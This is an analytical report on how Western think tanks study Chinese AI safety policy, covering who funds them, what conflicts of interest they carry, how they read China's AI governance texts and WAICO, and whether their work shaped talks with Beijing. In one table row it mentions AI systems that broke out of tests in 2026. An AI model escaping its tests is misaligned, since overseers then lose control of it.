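Full disclosure could endanger Chinese contacts. Ito and colleagues found that a quarter of the scholars they surveyed in Japan had avoided naming Chinese collaborators or sources in their publications. A reasonable compromise is to name the institution that issued the formal invitation, which the authorities know about anyway, and to describe everyone else by number and type, for example "six company researchers and two people who advise regulators". Even this description can identify someone in a small field, so the contacts should have a say in what is disclosed.

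Authors should also say which claims come from documents and which from interviews, and note when a source would benefit from being believed. DigiChina's forum on the same WAIC covered a speech, two government initiatives and a model launch, all of which readers could look up. One respondent to the 2018 survey advised reading the available documents before any interview, since people say more to a visitor who knows the subject. Reading first also makes it easier to notice when a host's account differs from the written record. Other respondents recommended combining sources from several places, so that losing one archive or host would not end a project.

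Truex wants scholars to discuss the limits on their research in the papers themselves. For AI policy, those limits would include interviews that fell through and questions that hosts declined to answer. But disclosure can't reveal a topic that an author dropped before starting. To find such gaps, an editor could ask a specialist who no longer expects to get a Chinese visa what the draft is missing.

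## Who pays for the research, and what its authors gain from engagement

Donors, like Chinese hosts, can influence analysts because they can withdraw something the analysts need. In 2024 Brookings named two donors to its dialogue with Tsinghua, without giving amounts: the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity. Andrew Forrest, who co-founded Minderoo, made his fortune from iron ore that goes mostly to China, so he has an interest in calm relations with China. Nothing the dialogue has published suggests that this interest affected its work.

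### The grants

Most of the other publicly recorded grants come from people who worry about extreme risks from AI. The largest donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, pays for most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. Open Philanthropy now calls itself Coefficient Giving, but it made the grants below under its old name.

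Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)* describes a grant for a two-year project on international AI governance that Sheehan leads. Open Philanthropy had supported a similar project of his in March 2022. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025) describes a much larger, four-year grant. Years earlier, Open Philanthropy supported research on the global politics of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Ding wrote his 2018 report.

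Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, chooses many of his grants with the help of panels of evaluators. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists most of that year's results. The Future of Life Institute, the American nonprofit that published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training, has a grant page for the Oxford China Policy Lab.

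The Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, began as a project of the research group FAR.AI and became an independent nonprofit in 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). It has received grants from Open Philanthropy (*Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses*) and the Packard Foundation (*SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*).

| Recipient | Source of money | Amount | Year | Purpose |
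|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | Berggruen Institute, Minderoo Foundation | Not given | By 2024 | Meetings |
| Carnegie | Open Philanthropy | $597,717 | 2022 | Sheehan's AI governance research |
| Carnegie | Good Ventures | $443,732 | 2025 | The same, including frontier AI companies |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Open Philanthropy | $429,770 | About 2018 | Global politics of AI |
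| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Good Ventures | $5,423,018 | 2025 | Technical AI governance |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Tallinn | $311,000 | 2025 | General support |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | Future of Life Institute | $252,000 | 2023 | General support |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | Tallinn | $719,000 | 2025 | General support |
| GovAI | Tallinn | $756,000 | 2025 | General support |
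| Safe AI Forum | Open Philanthropy | $1,167,513 | By 2025 | AI policy |
| Safe AI Forum | Packard Foundation | $450,000 | 2025–2026 | International Dialogues |
| Concordia AI | Unnamed companies | Not given | By May 2024 | Consulting |

Not all of this money pays for research on China. The largest Oxford grant is for students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty who do technical analysis, and the university's China researchers may receive none of it. Tallinn's figures are recommendations, and they include pledges to match other donors' gifts, which make up $239,000 of the Oxford China Policy Lab's total and $696,000 of GovAI's.

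Some of Tallinn's evaluators work on the subjects he funds. In 2025 they included Nathan Labenz, who later reported on his trip to Chinese labs, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who later led an expert report with Zeng Yi. Two of MIRI's leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, also took part in the round, in which MIRI was recommended for about $1.6 million. Only $46,000 of that came from the track they worked in, and the rest came from tracks they did not evaluate.

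### What Concordia has disclosed

In the May 2024 report, Zhou, Ng and Tse disclosed that Concordia had received consulting fees from "various companies" in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. They said that none of this work was related to the report and that they believed their findings were objective. They did not name the clients or give amounts. They ruled out funding from governments and political groups but did not mention foundations.

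Readers therefore can't tell whether any company in the report was a client, so they can't treat criticism of a company as a sign of independence or silence about one as a reason for suspicion. This matters more now that Concordia publishes risk scores for companies' models.

The 2024 statement also may not hold for later years. Concordia AI's *Frontier AI Safety in 2026* (2026), an invitation to an event in Singapore, acknowledges the support of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and SGInnovate, a government-backed technology investor. "Support" could mean money, a room or publicity. The difference is important because Concordia also reports on AI safety in Singapore.

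### Politico's investigation

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, 2023) examined Open Philanthropy's influence. Open Philanthropy paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had helped create. Three senators with leading roles in AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to CSET and more than $15 million to RAND, another think tank.

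Politico also reported that Open Philanthropy's senior officer for AI policy sat on Anthropic's board and that Moskovitz had invested in the company. Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, feared that experts in the network would distract Congress from present harms such as bias and misinformation. She also thought that licensing advanced AI, which some of them favored, would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors.

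Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that many grantees did not share the organization's concerns about catastrophe and that it had played no active role in selecting or placing the fellows. He argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden the leading companies more than their smaller rivals. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into his philanthropy. CSET and RAND both said that donors did not control their findings.

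Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, denied that it screened applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. But Politico found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document that said the programme would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also welcomed ideological diversity, so it does not prove that Horizon excluded anyone who disagreed.

Politico has strong evidence of where the money went and much weaker evidence that it changed anyone's conclusions. In its most suggestive example, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a licensing proposal to outside policy groups in the same month that RAND received a large grant for AI research. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the draft was unfinished and denied that the grant had affected its recommendations.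 Alstott may well have favored licensing anyway. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing, which doesn't fit the idea that the network was simply promoting what Anthropic wanted.

The investigation was about American AI regulation, but its figures also help to test whether this money favors engagement with China. CSET received more than 90 times as much as Sheehan's two Carnegie projects combined. CSET's many subjects include the Chinese military's chip purchases, the topic of "Silicon Twist". According to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a further $240,597 went to an initiative on export controls for AI chips. A donor who wanted only friendly reports about China would probably not have spent money this way. These donors seem to care more about extreme AI risk than about any particular policy towards Beijing.

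### Jobs, events and reputations

Many people who write about Chinese AI safety also gain from contact with China in ways that grant databases don't show. In July 2026 Concordia AI combined the news of Xi's attendance at WAIC with an invitation to its own forum there. The forum and Tse's post as an adviser to WAIC both become more valuable as foreigners take the conference more seriously.

Tse sits on the AI Industry Alliance's safety committee and, according to GovAI, on the steering committee of the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. His colleague Ng manages unofficial dialogues and publishes research on Chinese AI safety (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Kwan Yee Ng*), so she may have to write about people whose cooperation she needs for the next meeting.

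Concordia co-wrote Shanghai AI Lab's risk framework, and Concordia's staff contributed to a companion report that evaluated more than 20 models in seven areas of risk, according to The Cognitive Revolution. In AI Frontiers, Singer and his co-authors used this work as evidence that China takes safety seriously. They named Concordia as the lab's partner, but readers may not know that Concordia was founded to promote AI safety. The framework is still evidence of some interest in safety, because the lab chose to put its name to it. It would be much better evidence if the lab had delayed or changed a model because of it.

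Dialogue organizers also have reasons to describe their talks as successful. Brookings promised that its talks with Tsinghua would "continue apace" in the same statement that listed their achievements. Calling the talks useless would have weakened the organizers' case for another grant. But the teams later published separate glossaries that made their disagreements easy to see, which they could have avoided if they had only wanted to advertise agreement.

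Singer and colleagues had proposed the 2025 WAIC as a "litmus test" of CnAISDA's influence. Carnegie then co-hosted a workshop on the conference's sidelines with Concordia and both Oxford groups, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025). Carnegie's researchers were thus judging a conference from which their own institution benefited. Their later criticism suggests that this did not silence them. In AI Frontiers, Singer and his co-authors noted that DeepSeek was missing from a renewed set of safety commitments and wrote that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the earlier Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

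### How money could affect a report

Donors can shape a field without asking for a particular answer, and the clearest evidence here is of their influence on which questions get studied. Open Philanthropy, concerned about extreme risks, invited proposals on AI governance in six subject areas. Carnegie's 2025 grant also came through a request for proposals on AI governance. An analyst who wants to study police use of AI in China may have to find another donor.

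Sheehan's publications suggest that this influence has limits. During the two years of his 2022 grant, he wrote in detail about recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which have little to do with human extinction. He has since written more about frontier risk, but Chinese policy has also moved in that direction, so he might have followed it whoever funded him.

Donors can also affect hiring, since their grants create jobs in some subjects and not in others. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, announced in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he was moving to Carnegie as a visiting scholar. He said he left Open Philanthropy because he no longer did much grantmaking. His move shows a close connection between the two organizations, but it reveals little about Carnegie's work on China because he planned to write about dangerous AI capabilities.

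There is less evidence that donors influence what gets published. Open Philanthropy's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — Work on India and China* (2015) records an older grant of $100,000 to Carnegie, and Longterm Wiki's *Brookings Institution* describes a similar one to Brookings. Good Ventures expected private briefings from Brookings' scholars and thought much of what it learned would not become public. The Brookings grant, which was not for the AI dialogue, shows that donors may hear things that ordinary readers don't, but not that they prevent anyone from publishing.

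There is no direct evidence that donors or clients have changed the wording of reports on Chinese AI safety. Concordia may have made the summary of its 2024 edition milder to please clients, but there are also more ordinary explanations. Drafts and correspondence would help settle the question.

### The sceptics' interests

The critics have donors and institutional interests too. *Red Lines* states that CNAS does no lobbying, accepts foreign money only for research and scholarly activities, and publishes its list of donors every year. That list makes conflicts of interest easier to spot than Concordia's reference to "various companies" did. According to Politico, CNAS has also received several Open Philanthropy grants, including one in 2020 for work by its researcher Paul Scharre, who later advocated licensing advanced AI. Open Philanthropy has also funded Carnegie, but the two institutions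 still write about China differently.

CNAS has a more obvious interest because it is a defence think tank whose audience expects it to identify threats. *Red Lines* covers how Chinese AI threatens American national security in its first main chapter and assesses current Chinese systems after that. Readers therefore read about the systems as threats before they learn what the systems can do, although this order does not make the assessment wrong.

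Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, founded and chairs SCSP. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Politico that Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook" as Schmidt's network in Washington. SCSP's work would seem less urgent if its analysts concluded that China was careful with AI. Lee's argument that China's debate is mostly about the Party's control suits her employer, and Tse's argument that China takes safety seriously suits his.

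The Bitcoin Policy Institute, which alleges that foreign money supports American opposition to data centres, deserves the same scrutiny. Bitcoin miners also need large buildings full of computers and a lot of electricity, so restrictions on data centres could affect them. That is a reason to check the Institute's sources, but it does not show that the allegation is false.

### When an interest should change a reader's mind

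An invented example shows how an analyst's interest affects the value of a report. A reader thinks it equally likely that Chinese labs take frontier safety seriously and that they don't. A disinterested analyst gets the answer right 90% of the time. Another analyst, who benefits from good news about China, reports that the labs are serious 98% of the time when they are and 70% of the time when they aren't.

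| Report | Confidence if the analyst is disinterested | Confidence if the analyst benefits from good news |
|---|---|---|
| The labs are serious | 90% | 58% |
| The labs are not serious | 90% | 94% |

Good news from an analyst who gains by reporting it should barely change a reader's mind, but bad news from that analyst should change it more than the same news from a disinterested one. Concordia's finding that leading American models have stronger safeguards than Chinese ones is therefore more convincing than it would be from a disinterested source. Lee's concession that loss of control has a place in Chinese policy is also more convincing, because it weakens the case readers would expect SCSP to make.

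An author's interests matter less when readers can check the evidence. Anyone who reads Chinese can look up the Third Plenum's clause on AI safety, whoever paid for the analysis. Interests matter more for private interviews, the choice of experts to quote, and test scores that outsiders cannot reproduce, so those parts of a report need the most careful checking. Rejecting every author with a stake would mean rejecting Carnegie, Concordia, CSET, CNAS and SCSP, and relying on people who know much less about China.

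Better disclosure would make checking easier. *Our Funding*, from the research group Epoch AI, lists the date and amount of every donation of $70,000 or more to the group, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Concordia could tell readers whether any company whose models it scores has paid it, even if it has promised its clients confidentiality.

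## Two readings of China's Global AI Governance Initiative and 2025 Action Plan

China's foreign ministry has put the Global AI Governance Initiative and the 2025 Action Plan online in English, so readers can check them directly, but analysts draw opposite conclusions from them. Concordia AI has emphasized the safety proposals, while hawkish analysts see an attempt to set global AI rules and win support in developing countries. The two sides rely on partly different clauses, and neither discusses every clause.

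Xi Jinping introduced the Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries involved in China's overseas infrastructure programme. This was two weeks before Britain's AI summit at Bletchley. China's UN mission sent the Initiative to the Secretary-General in a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). WAIC published the Action Plan on 26 July 2025. ANSI, the American standards institute, noted in *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) that the White House had released its own AI plan a few days earlier. The Action Plan did not replace the Initiative, which China submitted to a UN commission in November 2025 as its *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025).

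### What the two texts contain

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the official English versions of both documents. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) contains 11 short proposals, and the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) contains 13 longer ones.

| Subject | Initiative, 2023 | Action Plan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" | "Controllability" as a general aim |
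| Risk testing | A testing system based on levels of risk | A similar system, plus information sharing and emergency response |
| Sovereignty | Suppliers must obey the laws of the countries they serve; no use of AI to manipulate opinion or interfere abroad | Respect for sovereignty and "developmental differences" |
| Technology blocs | Opposition to "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" | "Reduce and remove technology barriers" |
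| Open source | Public release of AI technologies on open-source terms | Open-source communities with safety guidelines; open flow of "non-sensitive" resources |
| Developing countries | A greater voice, and assistance | Infrastructure, joint laboratories, training, mutual recognition of safety assessments |
| United Nations | Discussions there on a new institution to govern AI | The UN as the "main channel"; support for its scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI |

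The plan lacks the line about human control, but this was probably not a change of policy. Concordia AI reported that Premier Li Qiang told the same conference that humanity should always control AI, and Xi made the same point a year later.

The stated aims also look different in English. In 2023 China wanted AI to be "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable", and in 2025 it wanted to ensure "safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness". Both lists almost certainly begin with *anquan*, which can mean either "security" or "safety", so the new wording isn't evidence that Beijing moved from one to the other.

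The change on technology blocs is more substantial. "Unilateral coercive measures" almost certainly refers to American export controls, which Washington had tightened the day before Xi introduced the Initiative. The Action Plan's phrase about barriers is much milder, perhaps because the organizers wanted more countries to support the plan. The plan also leaves out military AI, although the Initiative urged "major countries" to be prudent about it. Neither text includes a deadline, a budget or the phrase "human rights".

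### The engagement reading

Concordia AI's summary of the plan concentrated on risk assessments, emergency response, traceability, interpretability research and safety guidelines for open-source communities. Concordia AI concluded that the plan "signals strong support for international safety measures", but warned that its practical effect was uncertain because it came out under the conference's name, not the central government's, and no public body was responsible for carrying it out.

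The Initiative has more authority because Xi introduced it, and officials in China used it. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standardization for European organizations, reported that within about two weeks Gao Lin, who ran a CAC bureau, suggested using it as a guiding framework for technical standards. TC260 published the first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 to implement the Initiative. This is the engagement side's best evidence, since a text that China first presented to foreigners led to work at home. But Gao also wanted to promote the Initiative at major events and in international exchanges, which is what a hawkish analyst would expect.

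Carnegie's Scott Singer argues for engagement on different grounds, which don't depend on the wording of either text. Singer (2026) wrote in May that some of the most useful precautions, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, have to be global, but that the United States and China must lay the foundation for everyone else. If he is right, a Chinese-led organization without the United States can do only part of what is needed.

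The Initiative gives some support to the argument about the meaning of *anquan* that Colville linked to the Action Plan's release. The Initiative's first proposal makes "social security", meaning the security of society and not pensions, a precondition for developing AI. Chinese regulators use the same idea to justify controls on content.

### The hawkish reading

Carnegie has also published a critic of China's AI diplomacy, Basu, who studies disputes over digital sovereignty at Leiden University. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) argues that Beijing used to spread its influence mainly by exporting equipment and now also wants to reshape international rules and institutions. Basu cites the plan's description of the UN as the "main channel", a UN resolution on AI and development that China sponsored in 2024, and a group of about eighty countries and UN entities that China leads with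 Zambia. He thinks China prefers the UN because it increasingly believes it can control the organization.

Audrye Wong and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, explain how this could hurt American companies. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a government that buys cheap Chinese data centres, takes advice from Chinese consultants and then copies Chinese regulations because that is easiest. Chinese models would already comply, but an American developer would have to build a separate model for that country, censor its existing one or leave the market. Their evidence includes plans for joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia and efforts to translate Chinese standards for Southeast Asian governments. This shows that China is promoting its standards, but not that any of these countries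 has adopted its political content rules.

Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 objects mainly to the emphasis on sovereignty. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection from the Central European institute CEIAS, he argues that this emphasis frees governments from international human rights law. Neither the Initiative nor the Action Plan mentions "human rights", which supports his argument. But the Initiative's sovereignty clause also requires suppliers to obey local law, so a country with strong free-speech protections could use the clause against a Chinese model that censors its citizens' questions.

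China is open about its interest in writing rules. In 2023 a foreign ministry spokesperson said the Initiative "draws up blueprints for relevant international discussions and rule-making", according to the state-run newspaper Global Times.

| Clause | Concordia AI, on the plan | Basu, Wong and Fedasiuk | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Reports Li's remark; the plan has no such clause | Skip it | Mainly the engagement reading |
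| Risk testing | Uses it | Use it | Both |
| Technical standards | Uses them | Use them | Both |
| Sovereignty | Skips it | Use it | Mainly the hawkish reading |
| Blocs and barriers | Skips them | Skip them | Mainly the hawkish reading |
| Open source | Uses the safety guidelines | Discuss the spread of Chinese open models instead | Both |
| Developing countries | Uses it | Use it | Both |
| United Nations | Uses it | Use it | Both |

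Some omissions are natural, because Concordia AI was writing for people interested in safety, and the critics were writing about influence and competition. It is more surprising that the three critics skip the clause on blocs, which is the best textual evidence that China wants other countries to oppose American export controls. According to China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a Chinese open-source institute has since explicitly contrasted an open, Chinese-led approach with an American one based on export controls and technology blocs. China's own AI export controls make that contrast less convincing.

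### How one clause can serve two purposes

Mutual recognition of safety assessments shows how the two readings can both be right. Suppose an African government agrees to accept Chinese test results instead of testing every model itself. If the Chinese testers check whether a model helps people make a pathogen, the country becomes safer at little expense. If they also check for violations of "core socialist values", it also accepts China's political criteria. In both cases, Chinese companies gain easier access to the country's market.

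A government can therefore fear a danger and also use it to gain influence, so China's officials may believe in a safety proposal that also benefits China. Wong and Fedasiuk likewise urge the United States to take part in international AI governance to protect both its security and its companies' markets. They acknowledge that the United States and China both want to stop terrorists and criminals from misusing AI.

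### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's plan for a new international body is a better test of the two readings than the wording of either text. Li proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the 2025 WAIC, and that autumn Concordia AI still found details "sparse". On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 signatories as of 7 August, with 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. It quotes a Chinese estimate that these countries have nearly half the world's population, but China alone accounts for more than a third of that total.

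The Initiative supported talks "within the United Nations framework" on an institution to govern AI, but WAICO is an independent body outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes. A Chinese vice foreign minister had said WAICO could complement the UN's work. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, calling WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative. So far China has used WAICO to add to the UN's efforts, not to replace them, though Basu expects China to use it to coordinate votes at the UN.

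Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, goes through the agreement article by article. A Council of member states makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council tries to reach consensus. If that fails, a decision needs the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting. At least two-thirds of all members must attend. If all 37 signatories joined and each had one vote, 25 would have to attend and 17 could then carry a decision. The rules he describes give China no veto, so its influence would have to come from its money, its technology and its role as host.

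### What each reading predicts

| | If fear of AI risk is the main motive | If influence over rules is the main motive |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Money for safety research and testing | Money for training, infrastructure and the spread of Chinese models |
| Testing bodies | A body that can test models, including Chinese ones | Acceptance of Chinese standards, without inspections in China |
| Membership | A serious effort to include countries with frontier developers | As many developing countries as possible |
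| Safety within WAICO | A separate function or department | A general aim |

On funding, the early announcements fit the influence reading better. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) reports that China offered 5,000 training places for developing countries. Xi also promised cooperation centres and an AI weather-warning system. Some of the training could cover safety, but none of these is mainly a safety project. The agreement provides for annual contributions from members. It also allows gifts from companies and individuals, but the Council must approve them and they may not distort WAICO's purposes. AI companies that want to sell to WAICO's members could therefore help fund the organization.

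WAICO has no testing body so far, although its Council can create new bodies. The functions Magliveras lists include a platform for matching supply and demand, which resembles the Action Plan's "matchmaking events" for the AI industry, but not the plan's mutual recognition of safety assessments. An article on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog had proposed a WAICO with the power to monitor compliance with safety standards, and compared the need for such a body with the need for the International Atomic Energy Agency, but Magliveras lists no similar power. China and the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN agreed in September 2025 to launch an AI safety network in 2026, according to Wong and Fedasiuk, so a regional body outside WAICO may do some of this work.

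The membership also fits the hawkish reading. The magazine India's World found no Western or strongly Western-aligned country among the founders, and the Indian think tank CPPR reports that India stayed out as well. But any state can apply, and the Trump administration would almost certainly have refused to join. At the UN in September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the United States would "totally reject" centralized global governance of AI. The absence of the United States is therefore weak evidence about whom China wanted in the organization.

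Safety is one of WAICO's four stated purposes, but none of its listed functions is specifically about safety. SESEC describes WAICO's priorities as building members' capacity, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN. The agreement limits the organization to civilian AI, so its members can't use it to pursue the Initiative's call for restraint in military AI.

These results don't prove that China is mainly exporting its rules. In the CEIAS collection, Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the institute, describes WAICO as mostly a framework for cooperation that China already has with individual countries. She thinks it may do more to win China partners, UN votes and users for its AI than to set norms. Her interpretation fits the early evidence best. Blablová adds that WAICO could still make AI safer if it led to stricter tests of Chinese models.

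WAICO is also weak evidence of whether Beijing fears losing control of AI, because few of its members have companies near the frontier. A government with that fear would want to talk to Washington, and China and the United States announced a dialogue on "super intelligence" two months after the signing. That fits Singer's view that global safety measures depend on those two countries.

### Claims that go beyond the texts

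Concordia AI made the plan sound a little more definite than it is. It listed a global framework for sharing information about threats, but the plan's official English version proposes a "widely recognized safety governance framework" and, separately, the sharing of information. Concordia AI seems to have combined the two. It also mentioned support for "joint testing", but the plan lists mutual recognition, which means accepting another country's results without necessarily testing together, among ways to help developing countries. Neither the plan nor the initiative mentions human extinction or biological weapons. Anyone who cites them as evidence of concern about catastrophic risk has to rely on broad phrases such as "human control" and "unprecedented risks".

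Wong and Fedasiuk depart further from the plan's wording. They write that its laboratories, safety assessments and datasets "risk excluding American competitors by design". The drafters addressed that passage to "leading countries in AI", which include the United States, and excluded nobody. Wong and Fedasiuk also treat "high-quality" data as a sign of Chinese censorship. They have some reason for suspicion, since China's rules on training data exclude some political content. But the plan's paragraph on data also favours the free flow of data and more diverse datasets. Eliminating algorithmic bias, another of their examples, is a common goal in Western policy too.

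Basu gives no evidence that Beijing thinks it can control the UN. He wrote in May that developing countries had not backed China's new institutions, but within two months 28 other countries had signed the WAICO agreement. Signing it didn't commit them to Chinese content rules, though, so he may still be right that most of them won't adopt China's vision of AI wholesale.

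## Whether these reports have changed Western decisions to include Beijing

Western leaders decided several times between 2023 and 2026 to talk to China about AI, often after analysts who favour such talks had recommended them. That sequence doesn't prove that the analysts influenced the decisions. A minister may invite Beijing because a Concordia report persuaded her, because her own officials suggested it, or because a new model has alarmed banks.

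### What would count as proof

To prove that a report changed a decision, someone would have to show that the report came out before the decision, that the people who decided had read it or been briefed on it, that they say it mattered, and that the other causes would not have been enough without it. Their acknowledgment is the hardest of these to get, since officials seldom credit outsiders.

A resemblance between a report's advice and later policy is weak evidence that the report influenced the policy. Sheehan traced Chinese regulations through rare phrases such as "algorithmic recommendation", and the same method would work on American policy if officials borrowed rare phrases. But most proposals for talks with China use familiar ideas. For example, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, so an analyst who proposed one for AI can't claim credit just because two governments later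 agreed on one.

In the table, "documented" would mean that all four conditions hold. "Plausible" means that the advice came before the decision and fits it, but has no known link to the people who made it. "Unsupported" means that the advice came too late, or that other causes are enough to explain the decision and nothing else points to the advice.

| Decision | Possible influence | Did it come first? | Other causes | Grade |
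|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain invites China to Bletchley, 2023 | Concordia's first annual report | No | Britain wanted all the leading AI powers there | Unsupported |
| Biden and Xi agree to AI talks, 2023 | Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | Yes | Alarm after ChatGPT; the Bletchley summit | Plausible |
| Statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | Yes | Existing American policy | Plausible |
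| Trump and Xi agree to a dialogue, May 2026 | Carnegie | Yes, by about a day | AI was already on the agenda; Anthropic's Mythos model | Unsupported |
| Incident channel and testing agenda, autumn 2026 | Chinese scholars; Carnegie | Yes | AI systems that broke out of tests that summer | Plausible |
| OpenAI supports contact with China, 2026 | Concordia's briefing | No | The company's own worries about safety | Unsupported |
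| Senator Sanders proposes a data-centre moratorium, 2026 | His panel with Chinese experts | No | An American campaign against data centres | Unsupported |

None of the decisions earns the top grade, although several of the meetings and briefings themselves are well documented.

### Britain's invitation and the Bletchley summit

James Cleverly, then Britain's foreign secretary, confirmed in September 2023 that the government had invited China. Concordia published its first *State of AI Safety in China* report in October, so the report can't have prompted the invitation.

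Liz Truss, a former prime minister, urged Rishi Sunak to withdraw China's invitation. Sunak replied publicly that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. His argument depends on China's AI capabilities, so he didn't need Concordia's evidence to make it, and it would hold even if no Chinese scientist worried about catastrophe.

Brian Tse attended the summit and shared the report with other guests. The report may have affected how they saw the Chinese delegation, or whether later hosts invited China. Advice that Concordia or its British contacts gave before September could also have mattered. Finding out would take documents or testimony from the people who prepared the summit, such as Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for it.

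### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Two weeks after Bletchley, Biden and Xi met in California and agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI risk. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had been meeting for four years by then, and some of their members had senior contacts on both sides. But others had the same idea, including Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, who had met Xi that July and then called publicly for the two countries to discuss AI.

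Brookings published a list of suggested topics a month before the official meeting in Geneva in May 2024, but it seems unlikely that both governments followed the experts' agenda. According to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift export controls.

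The organizations that explain these talks disagree about what the May 2024 meeting in Geneva achieved. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* says the meeting "produced" the agreement on human control of nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi announced in November. Singer writes that the meeting made no meaningful progress. Concordia may know something about the months in between, but the only evidence it offers is that the agreement came after the meeting.

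The case that unofficial talks influenced a decision is strongest for the nuclear statement. Brookings had published the principle as a view shared by both teams in the dialogue seven months before the presidents endorsed it, so Chinese experts close to their foreign ministry had already accepted it. The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy had already promised to keep a human "in the loop", so Washington needed no persuading, but China's agreement still needs explaining. The dialogue could have shown American officials that Beijing might agree, or shown Chinese officials that the wording would require little of them. Only the people who negotiated the statement could confirm either explanation.

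These reports may never change Western decisions to include Beijing. In the Brookings podcast from Geneva, David Edelman said he hoped unofficial talks gave officials better ideas than they would otherwise have, but he did not claim credit for a particular agreement. Governments like such talks because they can deny them, but this also leaves the organizers without the evidence they would need to claim success.

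### The dialogue agreed in May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and China's foreign ministry then announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Singer had urged them to do so in an article published on 13 May, but he began by noting that AI was already on the agenda. He could still have influenced what they discussed, though one day left very little time for that.

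The release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April explains the decision well enough without him. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, called the model's cyberattack capabilities unprecedented, and the model increased high-level concern in both countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against American banks at scale. After the summit, he said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Singer also gave Mythos as a reason for talks.

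Americans can also support talks without believing that China takes AI safety seriously or accepting anything Concordia has written. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, told an Asia Society event in July that talks show Washington where Chinese AI is going and where it is failing. Without them, she added, America would find it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them.

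Chinese experts had asked for talks months before the summit. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called on the governments to revive their dialogue, and in February Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference. These appeals are more likely to have influenced Beijing than Washington. Concordia AI, which reported them, claims only that Chinese experts help shape the debate in China, and warns that they don't speak for the government.

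### The "Super Intelligence Dialogue"

Bessent expected the first talks within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen. China's commerce ministry said China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue after he met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

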